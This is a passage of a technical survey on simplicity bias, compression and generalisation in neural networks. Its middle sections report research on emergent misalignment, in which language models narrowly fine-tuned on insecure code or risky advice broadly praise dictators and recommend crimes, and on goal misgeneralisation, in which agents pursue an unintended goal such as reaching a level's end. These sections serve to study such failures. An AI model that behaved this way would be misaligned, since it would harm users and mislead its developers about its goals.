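Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that ordinary training already behaves roughly as if it minimised a two-part code like the one in Shaw and colleagues' objective. The total cost of a rule is

L + N × b,

where L is the number of bits that describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and b is the average number of bits needed to record the correct label, given the rule's prediction. The learner pays L once but pays b for every example. A long rule is therefore worth its cost only if there are enough examples on which it saves bits.

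As an invented example, suppose a network has to sort photographs into land birds and water birds. A rule based on the background takes 200 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, so encoding each label given the rule's prediction takes another 0.469 bits. A rule based on the bird's shape takes 5,000 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time, so each label takes another 0.081 bits. The shape rule takes 4,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits per photograph, so the totals are equal at 4,800/0.388, or about 12,400 photographs. The shape rule has the smaller total only when there are more photographs than that.

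Another rule also identifies each photographer by small marks at the edge of the picture and stores which birds that person usually photographs. It takes 50,000 bits and is right 99.9% of the time. The table gives the total number of bits needed with each rule, and the number needed to store every label without a rule.

| Photographs | No rule | Background | Shape | Shape and photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
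| 100 | 100 | 247 | 5,008 | 50,001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 669 | 5,081 | 50,011 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 47,100 | 13,079 | 51,141 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 469,196 | 85,793 | 61,408 |

In this example, memorising the labels takes the fewest bits when there are 100 photographs. The shape rule, which is the one that works everywhere, takes the fewest only between about 12,400 and 650,000 photographs. Above that, the photographer rule takes the fewest. It predicts best on the training distribution, but what it has stored is useless for a photographer who wasn't in the training set. Marty and colleagues also conclude, in general, that more data can rule out a shortcut but can also favour a complicated rule that fails in new surroundings.

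If two rules fit the data equally well, b is the same for both, and no amount of data changes the choice. Both rules fit equally well in the task with digits and vehicles, so on this account a larger training set would not have helped. Exceptions to one rule can change the choice, but if they are rare, this takes many examples. Suppose the shape rule were always right and the background rule failed on one photograph in 1,000. Switching to the shape rule would then take about 420,000 photographs. If the background rule failed on one in ten, about 10,000 would be enough.

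### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training a small network to tell whether the handwritten digit in an image was less than 5. Each digit was red or green, and some images also had a pattern of black and white pixels in the last column. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers trained it from scratch on samples of many sizes.

In one version, the shape of the digit always gave the right label, and the colour gave it in 75% of the images. The network relied on colour when it had few examples and on shape when it had many. In another version, 15% of the labels contradicted the shape. The colour was useless by itself because its meaning depended on the pattern in the last column, but a network that memorised all 100 patterns could always use the colour to work out the label. The network relied mostly on shape at intermediate sample sizes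 and on the patterns at large ones. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched between rules more gradually than the theory predicts, because the theory's candidate rules each use separate features and a real network can use several features at once.

The result depends on how Marty and colleagues measured L. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and recorded how quickly the predictions improved. L is the total number of bits by which the early predictions were worse than those of the fully trained network. For example, if the predictions were worse by an average of half a bit over the first 1,000 examples and equally good after that, L would be 500. By this definition, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

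The experiment shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which feature it will use when several compete. This is a real prediction because L was measured in separate training runs, but it doesn't use the length of the shortest program. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster on a toy dataset, so learning speed and description length may be related. Marty and colleagues used a small network and simple images because measuring L requires training a new network for each of many sample sizes.

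### Polynomial degree as a measure of simplicity

Zhang, Li and colleagues rebuilt the digit-and-vehicle task to look for weaknesses in their measure of simplicity. To compute it, they gradually blend one input into another, record the network's output along the way, and fit a polynomial to these outputs. An output that changes at a steady rate needs only degree 1, while one that swings up and down needs a higher degree. The polynomial is a weighted sum of standard polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If cₖ is the weight of the one with degree k, the effective degree is the sum of |cₖ| × k. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on degrees 0, 1 and 2 give 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. They average the effective degree over many pairs of inputs to get the final score.

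Abbe and colleagues also used degree to explain which rule a network learns, but for functions whose inputs are bits. Effective degree also applies to image networks, and to language models if the numerical codes for words are blended. Across 27 ways of training an image network on CIFAR-10, effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than did the size of the weights or the sharpness of the loss (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change).

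Effective degree also tracked grokking in a transformer trained on division modulo 97 without weight decay. It rose while the network memorised, peaked near the start of generalisation, and then fell. The weight norm rose throughout the run, so by that measure the general rule would count as more complex than the memorised answers.

When Zhang, Li and colleagues added a penalty on effective degree to the training objective, an image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.8% to 90.8%. With the same penalty, the average accuracy of a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, rose from 53.7% to 55.3% on five test sets that differ from the training images. But the penalty made no difference on the digits and vehicles, because penalizing complexity does not push a network from an easy feature to a harder one. Accuracy with random digits was 47.95%, almost the same as before.

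### How much simplicity bias is best?

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the bias in CLIP models by replacing the ReLU neurons with an adjustable version. Setting a number β to 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values make it smoother. They measured the bias by dividing the network's sensitivity to coarse patterns by its sensitivity to fine detail. For ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7, but an earlier measure of simplicity, based on how much the output varies in total, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout.

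The table shows this model's accuracy in percent. The attacks use the network's own gradient to find tiny changes to an image that cause mistakes.

| Test | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of it | 90.74 | 91.04 | 91.79 | 92.05 |
| Images with noise, blur, fog and so on | 79.70 | 79.45 | 81.25 | 78.63 |
| Images under attack (PGD method) | 41.21 | 40.68 | 28.07 | 26.59 |

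A stronger bias slightly improved accuracy on the newer images but greatly reduced resistance to the attack. Chang and colleagues point to earlier work that found that classifying attacked images requires a more complicated boundary between classes. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the best average result came at β = 0.9, a weaker bias than was best on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50, the average improved only because the score on images like those in training rose from 42.47 to 46.20. On images from a shifted distribution, the score fell from 27.41 to 27.01.

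The experiments are evidence that the best strength of simplicity bias depends on the task. They are weaker evidence that simplicity itself caused each change, because smoother neurons can also affect other properties of a network, such as how easily an attacker can use its gradients.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training the finished models further on a small set of about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Two rules fit these data: write insecure code, or behave badly whatever the topic. Asking a model questions unrelated to code can show which rule it learned.

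*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned models praised dictators and recommended crimes, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Its measured size depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Models trained on secure code did not show it, nor did models trained on insecure code that the training data presented as educational. The insecure and educational datasets contain nearly the same code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference.

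In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They also report that experts surveyed before the original publication had not expected the effect.

A very small change to a model is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-1 adapters on only 9 layers of a model with 14 billion weights. A rank-1 adapter changes a table of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, that takes 10,240 new numbers instead of about 26 million.

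### The general solution and the narrow one

In words, "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else". But fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so what matters is how much that model must change to learn each rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes some complex rules easier to learn by storing part of their structure in the weights. If a model has already learned what a reckless or malicious speaker sounds like, it may need only a small change to speak that way everywhere.

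Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in internal activity gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

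When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Removing them during fine-tuning kept the model from learning the broad rule, but it also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach.

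Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Such measures concern how large a change to the weights is and how well its effect survives disturbance. They are closer to weight norm and volume than to program length.

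Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that fit the training data at least as well as others but behaved better on other questions. They found no strong example, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because all the runs used the same data and the same kind of fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have ended at the same local minimum.

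Nadaf found no flat direction, meaning one along which the loss hardly changes, among the directions in weight space associated with broad misalignment. The loss rose like the square of the distance in every case, and the total curvature was 6.9 times that of a comparable set of random directions. These measurements don't support the explanation that broad misalignment takes up an unusually large volume of weight settings, because some of the directions should then be flat. They don't contradict Soligo and colleagues, since Nadaf compared the directions with random ones and not with those of a narrow solution. They do show that a rule can be easy to learn without being flat. All of Nadaf's results come from a single model.

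### Other differences in the data

The framing of the code had less effect in Nadaf's fine-tuning runs than in the original experiment. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the same step on educational code. But the final models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on educational code, reversing the order found in the original experiment. The original result may depend on the size or type of model.

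Some of the effect may come from properties that nobody meant to test. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Length may have given the model an easier way than content to tell the two datasets apart. The first round of risky advice still produced broad misalignment, so length does not explain all of the misalignment.

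Forgetting may also cause broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Good chemistry answers don't fit a rule of behaving badly, so further training on almost any narrow subject may weaken the model's earlier safety training. Some of the misalignment may therefore have nothing to do with a choice between two rules.

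### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The same design can test which goal an agent has learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which an agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin usually went together with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, not to collect the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which the learned goal appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong later, even though the reward was specified correctly.

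An agent that scores poorly in new levels may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have lost its skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates these explanations by scoring agents on both the intended goal and an unintended one. In one maze game, a mouse is supposed to find cheese that usually lies in a corner, so it could learn to go to the corner instead. The agents scored well on levels where the two goals required the same behaviour. On levels that separated the goals, scores for the unintended goal were generally high where scores for the intended one were low. The agents could therefore still find their way around and pursue a goal, although training had never rewarded the unintended goal itself.

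The compression account suggests why more training levels of the same kind might not help. If the coin is always at the end, the two goals fit equally well, so extra levels wouldn't push the agent from one to the other. But the account was built for predicting labels, and applying it to rewards would require a way to count the bits that each goal saves. The coin experiment doesn't measure this. It shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but to support arguments that scheming goals are simpler, it would also have to show that the unintended goal has a shorter description.

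### The choice of rules

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which rules to compare, and a test that distinguishes two rules may not rule out others. For example, if every level ends on the right, an agent that fails to collect the coin may have learned either to reach the end or to keep moving right, and only tests on new levels could show which.

The choice of rules also affects how often a simplicity bias looks harmful. Shah and colleagues counted reliance on the easy feature as a failure in their test with digits and vehicles, so they could hardly have found a benefit. In the second version of the coloured digits, the intended rule was the simpler one, and the bias kept networks using it until the training set became large. The number of published failures is therefore weak evidence of how often the easiest rule is wrong in ordinary training data.

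Calling a rule easy because a network learned it doesn't explain why the network learned it. Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each feature's complexity separately, then predicting the sample size at which the network will switch from one feature to another. Nobody made a comparable prediction before emergent misalignment was discovered, and "behave badly everywhere" seemed like the simpler rule only after models had learned it. A stronger test would measure the complexity of the general and narrow solutions for several new datasets, predict how broadly each dataset will affect a model, and only then fine-tune the model on it.

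## Compression measured in large language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the better it predicts, the fewer bits it takes to store the text using the model. Researchers can therefore measure in bits how much regularity a model has found in its data, without first choosing two rules to compare.

### Log loss is a code length

For the sentence "The cat sat down", a model might give "The" a probability of 1/8 as the first word, then give "cat" 1/16, "sat" 1/4 and "down" 1/2. The log losses are 3, 4, 2 and 1 bits, 10 in total, and the whole sentence has a probability of 1/1,024.

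Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a code. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible first word, with widths equal to the probabilities, and keeps the piece for "The". The sender then divides that piece among the possible second words, and repeats this for each later word. After four words, the remaining piece is 1/1,024 wide, and a binary fraction of at most 12 digits identifies it. The receiver, who has the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off the words. The overhead is at most 2 bits for the whole message, which is negligible for a long text. A code that gave each of 50,000 words a binary number of the same length would need 64 bits for this sentence.

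Any regularity that the model misses adds bits to the compressed data. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 592-bit sequence of 74 numbers. It starts irregularly, counts up by threes, then by ones, then by fives, and ends by repeating an earlier stretch. The standard file compressor gzip doesn't shorten it. A language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits. With these predictions, encoding the next number takes about 2 bits in the middle of a count, but 11 bits at a jump to a new count. A program that specifies each count by its start, end and step takes 320 bits.

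### Counting the model as well

The 416 bits don't include the model, which the receiver must already have. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with one gigabyte of text would save nothing. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, report that large pretrained models compress data worse than standard algorithms when the compressed size includes their parameters. Using a smaller model doesn't necessarily help, because its predictions are worse.

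The sender can avoid transmitting the weights by using prequential coding, in which both sides train the network as they go. They start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first piece of text with the network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on that piece before moving on to the next, so their networks stay identical. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), a compressor that trains this way is one of the top two entries on the Large Text Compression Benchmark. Neural networks also lead the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia under limits on computation.

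Prequential coding also estimates the trained model's description length. The estimate is the number of extra bits the network needs because it is still learning, which Marty and colleagues also used to measure the complexity of colour and shape. On a graph of the loss during training, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

### GPT-3 and simple number sequences

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether language models favour number sequences with short descriptions. They wrote each sequence as a formula built from the number 2 and the position i, using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. To find the shortest formula for each sequence, they went through all formulas up to a certain size. They then measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3 assigned to the first 30 digits of each sequence.

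The probability GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for that sequence got longer. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had trained on an enormous amount of text, in which 0, 2, 4, 6 is more common than most other sequences, so the bias toward simple sequences may have come from the data.

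Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. They generated a million sequences of ten symbols, each with a new set of weights. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest repeating block, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. The networks were again exponentially more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones.

A second test used 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source. The coin-toss sequences had an average complexity of 98.36. The table shows the averages for the networks.

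| GPT-2 version | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is statistically beyond doubt but very small, so most of the trained models' preference for simple sequences came from training on text. But a small difference in the average is compatible with a strong bias towards a few sequences. If 0.37% of the random networks produced a constant sequence and the rest behaved like coin tosses, the average would fall to 98.00. Each constant sequence would then be about 10^27 times as likely as under coin tosses. The test therefore doesn't contradict the steep priors that Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks.

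GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020, and developers now do much more training after the models learn to predict text. The effect may well have the same direction in current models, but its size could be quite different.

### One bias for many kinds of data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single learner with a simplicity bias can work in many fields because real data from very different sources are compressible. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled its contents at random, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes, because much of the compression had depended on the original order.

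They also trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks. They turned each row into a picture with one pixel per feature. The network learned to classify these pictures well, although they contained no shapes or edges.

An Occam bound guaranteed most of the network's accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues kept the network's description short by letting training move the weights only along 250 to 2,000 random directions. With 1,000 directions and 4 bits for the distance along each, for example, a network takes 4,000 bits to describe. For 50,000 examples, the version of the bound that allows training mistakes then adds about 17 percentage points to the training error. They conclude that simplicity bias explains almost all of the network's success on tables. However, some of the simplicity came from their restriction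 on training, so the result is weaker evidence about networks that train normally.

Another experiment averaged the outputs of a small image network and a large one, with a penalty on the large one's share. The combination matched the small network on CIFAR-10, where the small one was better, scoring 93.86%. It matched the large network on the much larger ImageNet collection, where the large one was better, scoring 81.09%. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 71.99%, compared with 75.16% for the small network alone, so the penalty did not always lead to the best choice.

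The argument needs real data to be compressible in a way that networks can exploit. This is a stronger condition than low Kolmogorov complexity, because pseudorandom functions have low complexity but networks cannot exploit their structure. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers cannot carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. They also describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and say that the pattern may not hold for every dataset and model.

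### Error bounds for language models

The same kind of bound can apply to a language model. Researchers choose a code before seeing the data, train the model, compress it with that code, and put its compressed size in bits into the formula. The formula also requires an upper limit on the loss, which they can get by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction.

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than random guessing. They described each model by how far its weights had moved from their random starting values. To keep that description short, they stored each change to a table of weights as a product of two much smaller tables, and they restricted training to a limited number of directions,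 as in the experiment with tables. Neither method worked well enough by itself, but together they gave non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million weights, and the bounds improved as the models got larger.

Lotfi and colleagues say that this disproves the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data. It does so for the models they compressed, but *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that the 2023 bounds were non-vacuous only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text.

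One reason was the small number of examples. The words in a document depend on each other, so the earlier bounds counted each document as a single example. Suppose a compressed model is one megabyte, or 8 million bits. With a million documents, the formula adds about 1.7 times the whole range of the loss, which makes the bound useless. If each of a billion tokens could count as an example, the formula would add only about 5% of the range. The 2024 paper proves a bound that counts each token as an example, and this bound is non-vacuous for models with up to 70 billion weights.

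A bound only has to beat random guessing to be non-vacuous, though, which is a low standard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token. A bound of 12 bits would be non-vacuous, but a model with a loss of 12 bits on every token would give the correct token a probability of only 1 in 4,096. Real models do far better, so a bound of this size would leave most of their performance unexplained.

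A tight bound would guarantee that a compressible model with low training loss will do well on new data from the same source. It would not show that simplicity caused the model to generalise, or why training produced such a model. The cause could be the prior over functions, the optimiser or the regularity of the text. To test this, researchers would have to vary the strength of the bias while keeping the data fixed, as Mingard and colleagues did by changing the scale of the initial weights.

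### Training on the outputs of random programs

Researchers can also give a network a simplicity bias through its training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the data approximate the universal prior, within limits on program length and running time.

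Log loss leads the network to learn this prior. Suppose three quarters of the training sequences are 1111... and one quarter are 1010.... After the first 1, the network minimises its average loss by giving another 1 a probability of 3/4. If another 1 follows, the best prediction is 1s from then on. A network that minimises the loss must therefore make the same predictions as the weighted mixture of all the programs. It adjusts to each new sequence as it reads, without any change to its weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data are useful for training networks to predict a wide range of patterns. In a later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting the next token of large and varied datasets has a similar effect.

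Real networks only come close to the lowest possible loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the extra prediction error that can result. If a predictor's expected loss over a whole sequence is η bits above the minimum, its extra squared error, averaged over programs weighted as in training, is at most 0.69η. But on a single program of weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w, and Li and Teng prove that no better guarantee is possible.

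The proof constructs a predictor that guesses at random for N symbols after a rare opening, which has probability q in training, and predicts ideally everywhere else. Guessing adds at most one bit of loss per symbol and only happens with probability q, so the expected loss rises by at most qN bits. If the allowed increase η is 0.01 bits and q is one in a million, N can be 10,000. A predictor within a hundredth of a bit of the best possible loss could therefore guess at random 10,000 times in a row on a pattern with a description of about 20 bits.

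The theorem shows that a low average loss does not rule out such failures, but it doesn't show that trained networks have them. Li and Teng also prove that more training on a rare family of patterns improves the guarantee. If that family makes up 1% of the training data, the extra error depends on η/0.01 instead of η divided by a tiny weight. Their result also makes the choice of universal machine more important. If the interpreter between two machines is c bits long, the η term grows by a factor of up to 4^c when training uses the first machine and testing uses the second. For a 10-bit interpreter, this limit is about a million.

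### Asking a model for the shortest program

A model that predicts a sequence well may still be unable to write a short program that produces it. In the KoLMogorov Test, Yoran and colleagues gave models a sequence of bytes and asked for the shortest program that prints it. The sequences came from audio recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, cut into pieces of 128 bytes. They also made artificial sequences by combining simple operations such as counting, repeating and reversing.

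The table shows the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program. Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder-8B on a million artificial sequences and their programs.

| Model | Audio (8-bit) | DNA | Text | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

Most of the correct programs for real data didn't compress anything. In a sample Yoran and colleagues checked by hand, more than 95% contained the sequence itself, in full or in pieces. Even after compression with gzip, GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 43% to 94% longer than the compressed data. SeqCoder's programs for artificial sequences were 44% shorter, but its training was almost no use on real data.

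These scores date from March 2025. Models have since become much better at programming, so the scores do not show what current models can do. For the real data, nobody knows how short the best programs are, and many 128-byte pieces may have no program much shorter than themselves. Scores on these pieces may be low because short programs are hard to find, because few exist, or both. The artificial sequences avoid this problem because each has a known short program, and GPT-4o still failed on more than half of them.

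### Complexity for a learner with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity is the same for every learner, however little computation it can do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Consider all programs that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimises

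length of P + expected log loss of P on the data.

This is a two-part code like the one Shaw and colleagues used, with a limit on running time. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure a learner can extract within that limit. The expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

A million coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign each bit a probability of 1/2. The sequence 010101... has little of either. If a pseudorandom generator expands a key of 128 random bits into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of its output is little more than 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner limited to polynomial time, almost all of the output counts as entropy and almost none as epiplexity.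 They also prove that if certain cryptographic functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows with the size of the data. The proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, which is much slower than the growth they see with some natural data.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. One estimate is the area under the loss curve from prequential coding. A more rigorous estimate, which takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute, counts the bits needed to guide a second network through training on samples from the first. The first estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

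Finzi and colleagues illustrate the measure with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they soon predicted it perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was maximal and the estimated epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, which gave a high epiplexity. The three datasets have programs of nearly the same length, so nobody could have predicted these differences from Kolmogorov complexity.

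When Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games, putting the final position before the moves made the games harder to predict but raised the estimated epiplexity. The games' Kolmogorov complexity is the same in either order, apart from a small term.

The result for rule 30 also shows a gap between entropy as defined and entropy as estimated. A short program can compute the row after 48 steps exactly, with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, so by the definition the data has almost no entropy under any time limit that allows this many updates. The estimate is high because the networks did not find this program. A transformer did learn to predict the result of 8 steps of the same rule as well as possible, so the number of consecutive steps was probably part of the difficulty.

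## Whether the theory of universal induction explains real networks

The networks trained on rule 30 failed to find a very short program, but other networks have found short general rules that nobody described to them. Some researchers argue that these other networks succeed because deep learning roughly approximates Solomonoff's ideal learner. Others accept that networks have a simplicity bias but doubt that the theory of universal induction explains it.

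### Deep learning as a search for programs

One version of the view that the theory explains real networks is that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, which means searching for a program that fits the data. A program here is any computation made of small steps that each use only a few inputs, as a logic gate does. Supporters of this hypothesis suggest that gradient descent tends to arrive at short programs with reusable parts, even though it doesn't go through a list of programs.

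Their most direct evidence comes from inside trained networks. The clearest case is the network that learned modular addition by rotation, because researchers could read the whole method from its weights. In 2020 Olah and colleagues looked for similar structure in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They found a neuron that responds to cars and traced its inputs to neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies in the right positions. The network also reuses its edge detectors for many objects.

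Such clean results are rare. Supporters of the theory reply that researchers may be studying networks at the wrong level. In 2017 Jonas and Kording studied the chip of an old Atari console with methods from neuroscience, such as disabling single transistors. These methods did not reveal how the chip worked, even though it was designed to run programs. A network with messy internals could therefore still be running a program, though the messiness is not evidence that it is.

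A less direct argument starts from the number of inputs. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that a broad class of methods needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters to approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, where r measures smoothness. For an error of 0.1 and r = 2, that is about 100,000 parameters for 10 inputs and 10^50 for 100. Photographs have far more inputs, so networks can learn to classify them only because the functions involved have some special structure. That structure could plausibly be composition from small parts, since any function with a small circuit also has a small network, but the theorem doesn't exclude other kinds.

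Supporters also point out that networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations when they train on the same data, perhaps because they learn the same program. But the shared data and the training method, which is usually also the same, could produce this similarity even if the networks learn no program.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Nobody has defined what it means for a set of weights to contain a program. The function a network computes doesn't determine which program it contains. For addition modulo 97, a table of 9,409 answers and the rotation method are different programs that give the same output for every pair. The definition must therefore depend on the weights, but weights vary continuously, while programs are discrete. If someone gradually changed a network's weights from storing the table to implementing the rotation method, there would be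 no obvious point at which one program became the other.

A possible clue is that a network's effective size can change while its number of weights stays the same. For example, if a neuron never becomes active, the network computes the same function as a smaller network without it. The learning coefficient from singular learning theory measures this effective size, and in ordinary statistical models it equals half the number of parameters. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats the learning coefficient and minimum description length as two notions of simplicity. The program-synthesis hypothesis depends on a connection between them that holds for real networks.

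The other gap is in explaining how training finds short programs. Levin's universal search would need about 10^33 steps to find a 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps. Gradient descent is far faster on many tasks, but it follows the local slope of the loss, and the usual loss contains no term for program length. Supporters must explain how these local steps favour short programs, and why the search is so fast on many tasks but not on others, such as parity on many bits.

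### Wilson's more modest explanation

Wilson's explanation avoids both gaps because it doesn't require finding a program in the weights. It combines a flexible class of functions, a soft preference for simple ones and existing error bounds. The bounds apply however the network was trained, and their prior can differ from the one that guided training, although a poor match loosens the bounds. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used such a bound to guarantee, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

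Wilson also argues that the behaviour in the random-label experiment is not special to neural networks. A Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 with some labels altered and still generalise reasonably well, and its accuracy falls steadily as the share of altered labels rises. Good generalisation also doesn't always depend on the optimiser. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as those trained with gradients.

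Wilson suggests that good solutions take up more of the weight space. Adding parameters can increase the volume of flat regions, where many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Effective dimensionality estimates how many directions in weight space the data determine. It is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where λ is the curvature of the loss in each direction and α is a fixed constant. With α = 1, a network with three weights and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of about 1.9. In some experiments, larger networks had lower effective dimensionality after training than smaller ones.

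The theory of universal induction explains why a network that fits its data and compresses well should predict well, but it does not guarantee that a new problem will have such a solution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem, so a full explanation must give a reason to expect that it will.

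### Why past success cannot justify a bias

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But the remainder of

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

after division by 19 also fits all three examples, and it gives 9 for 0.

A statistician might prefer the first guess because it belongs to a small class, the 361 functions of the form ax + b. But the second guess belongs to a class of the same size, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Adding the same function to every member of a class doesn't change its capacity, so the standard theory gives both classes the same guarantee against overfitting. That guarantee gives no reason to choose the class that contains the true function.

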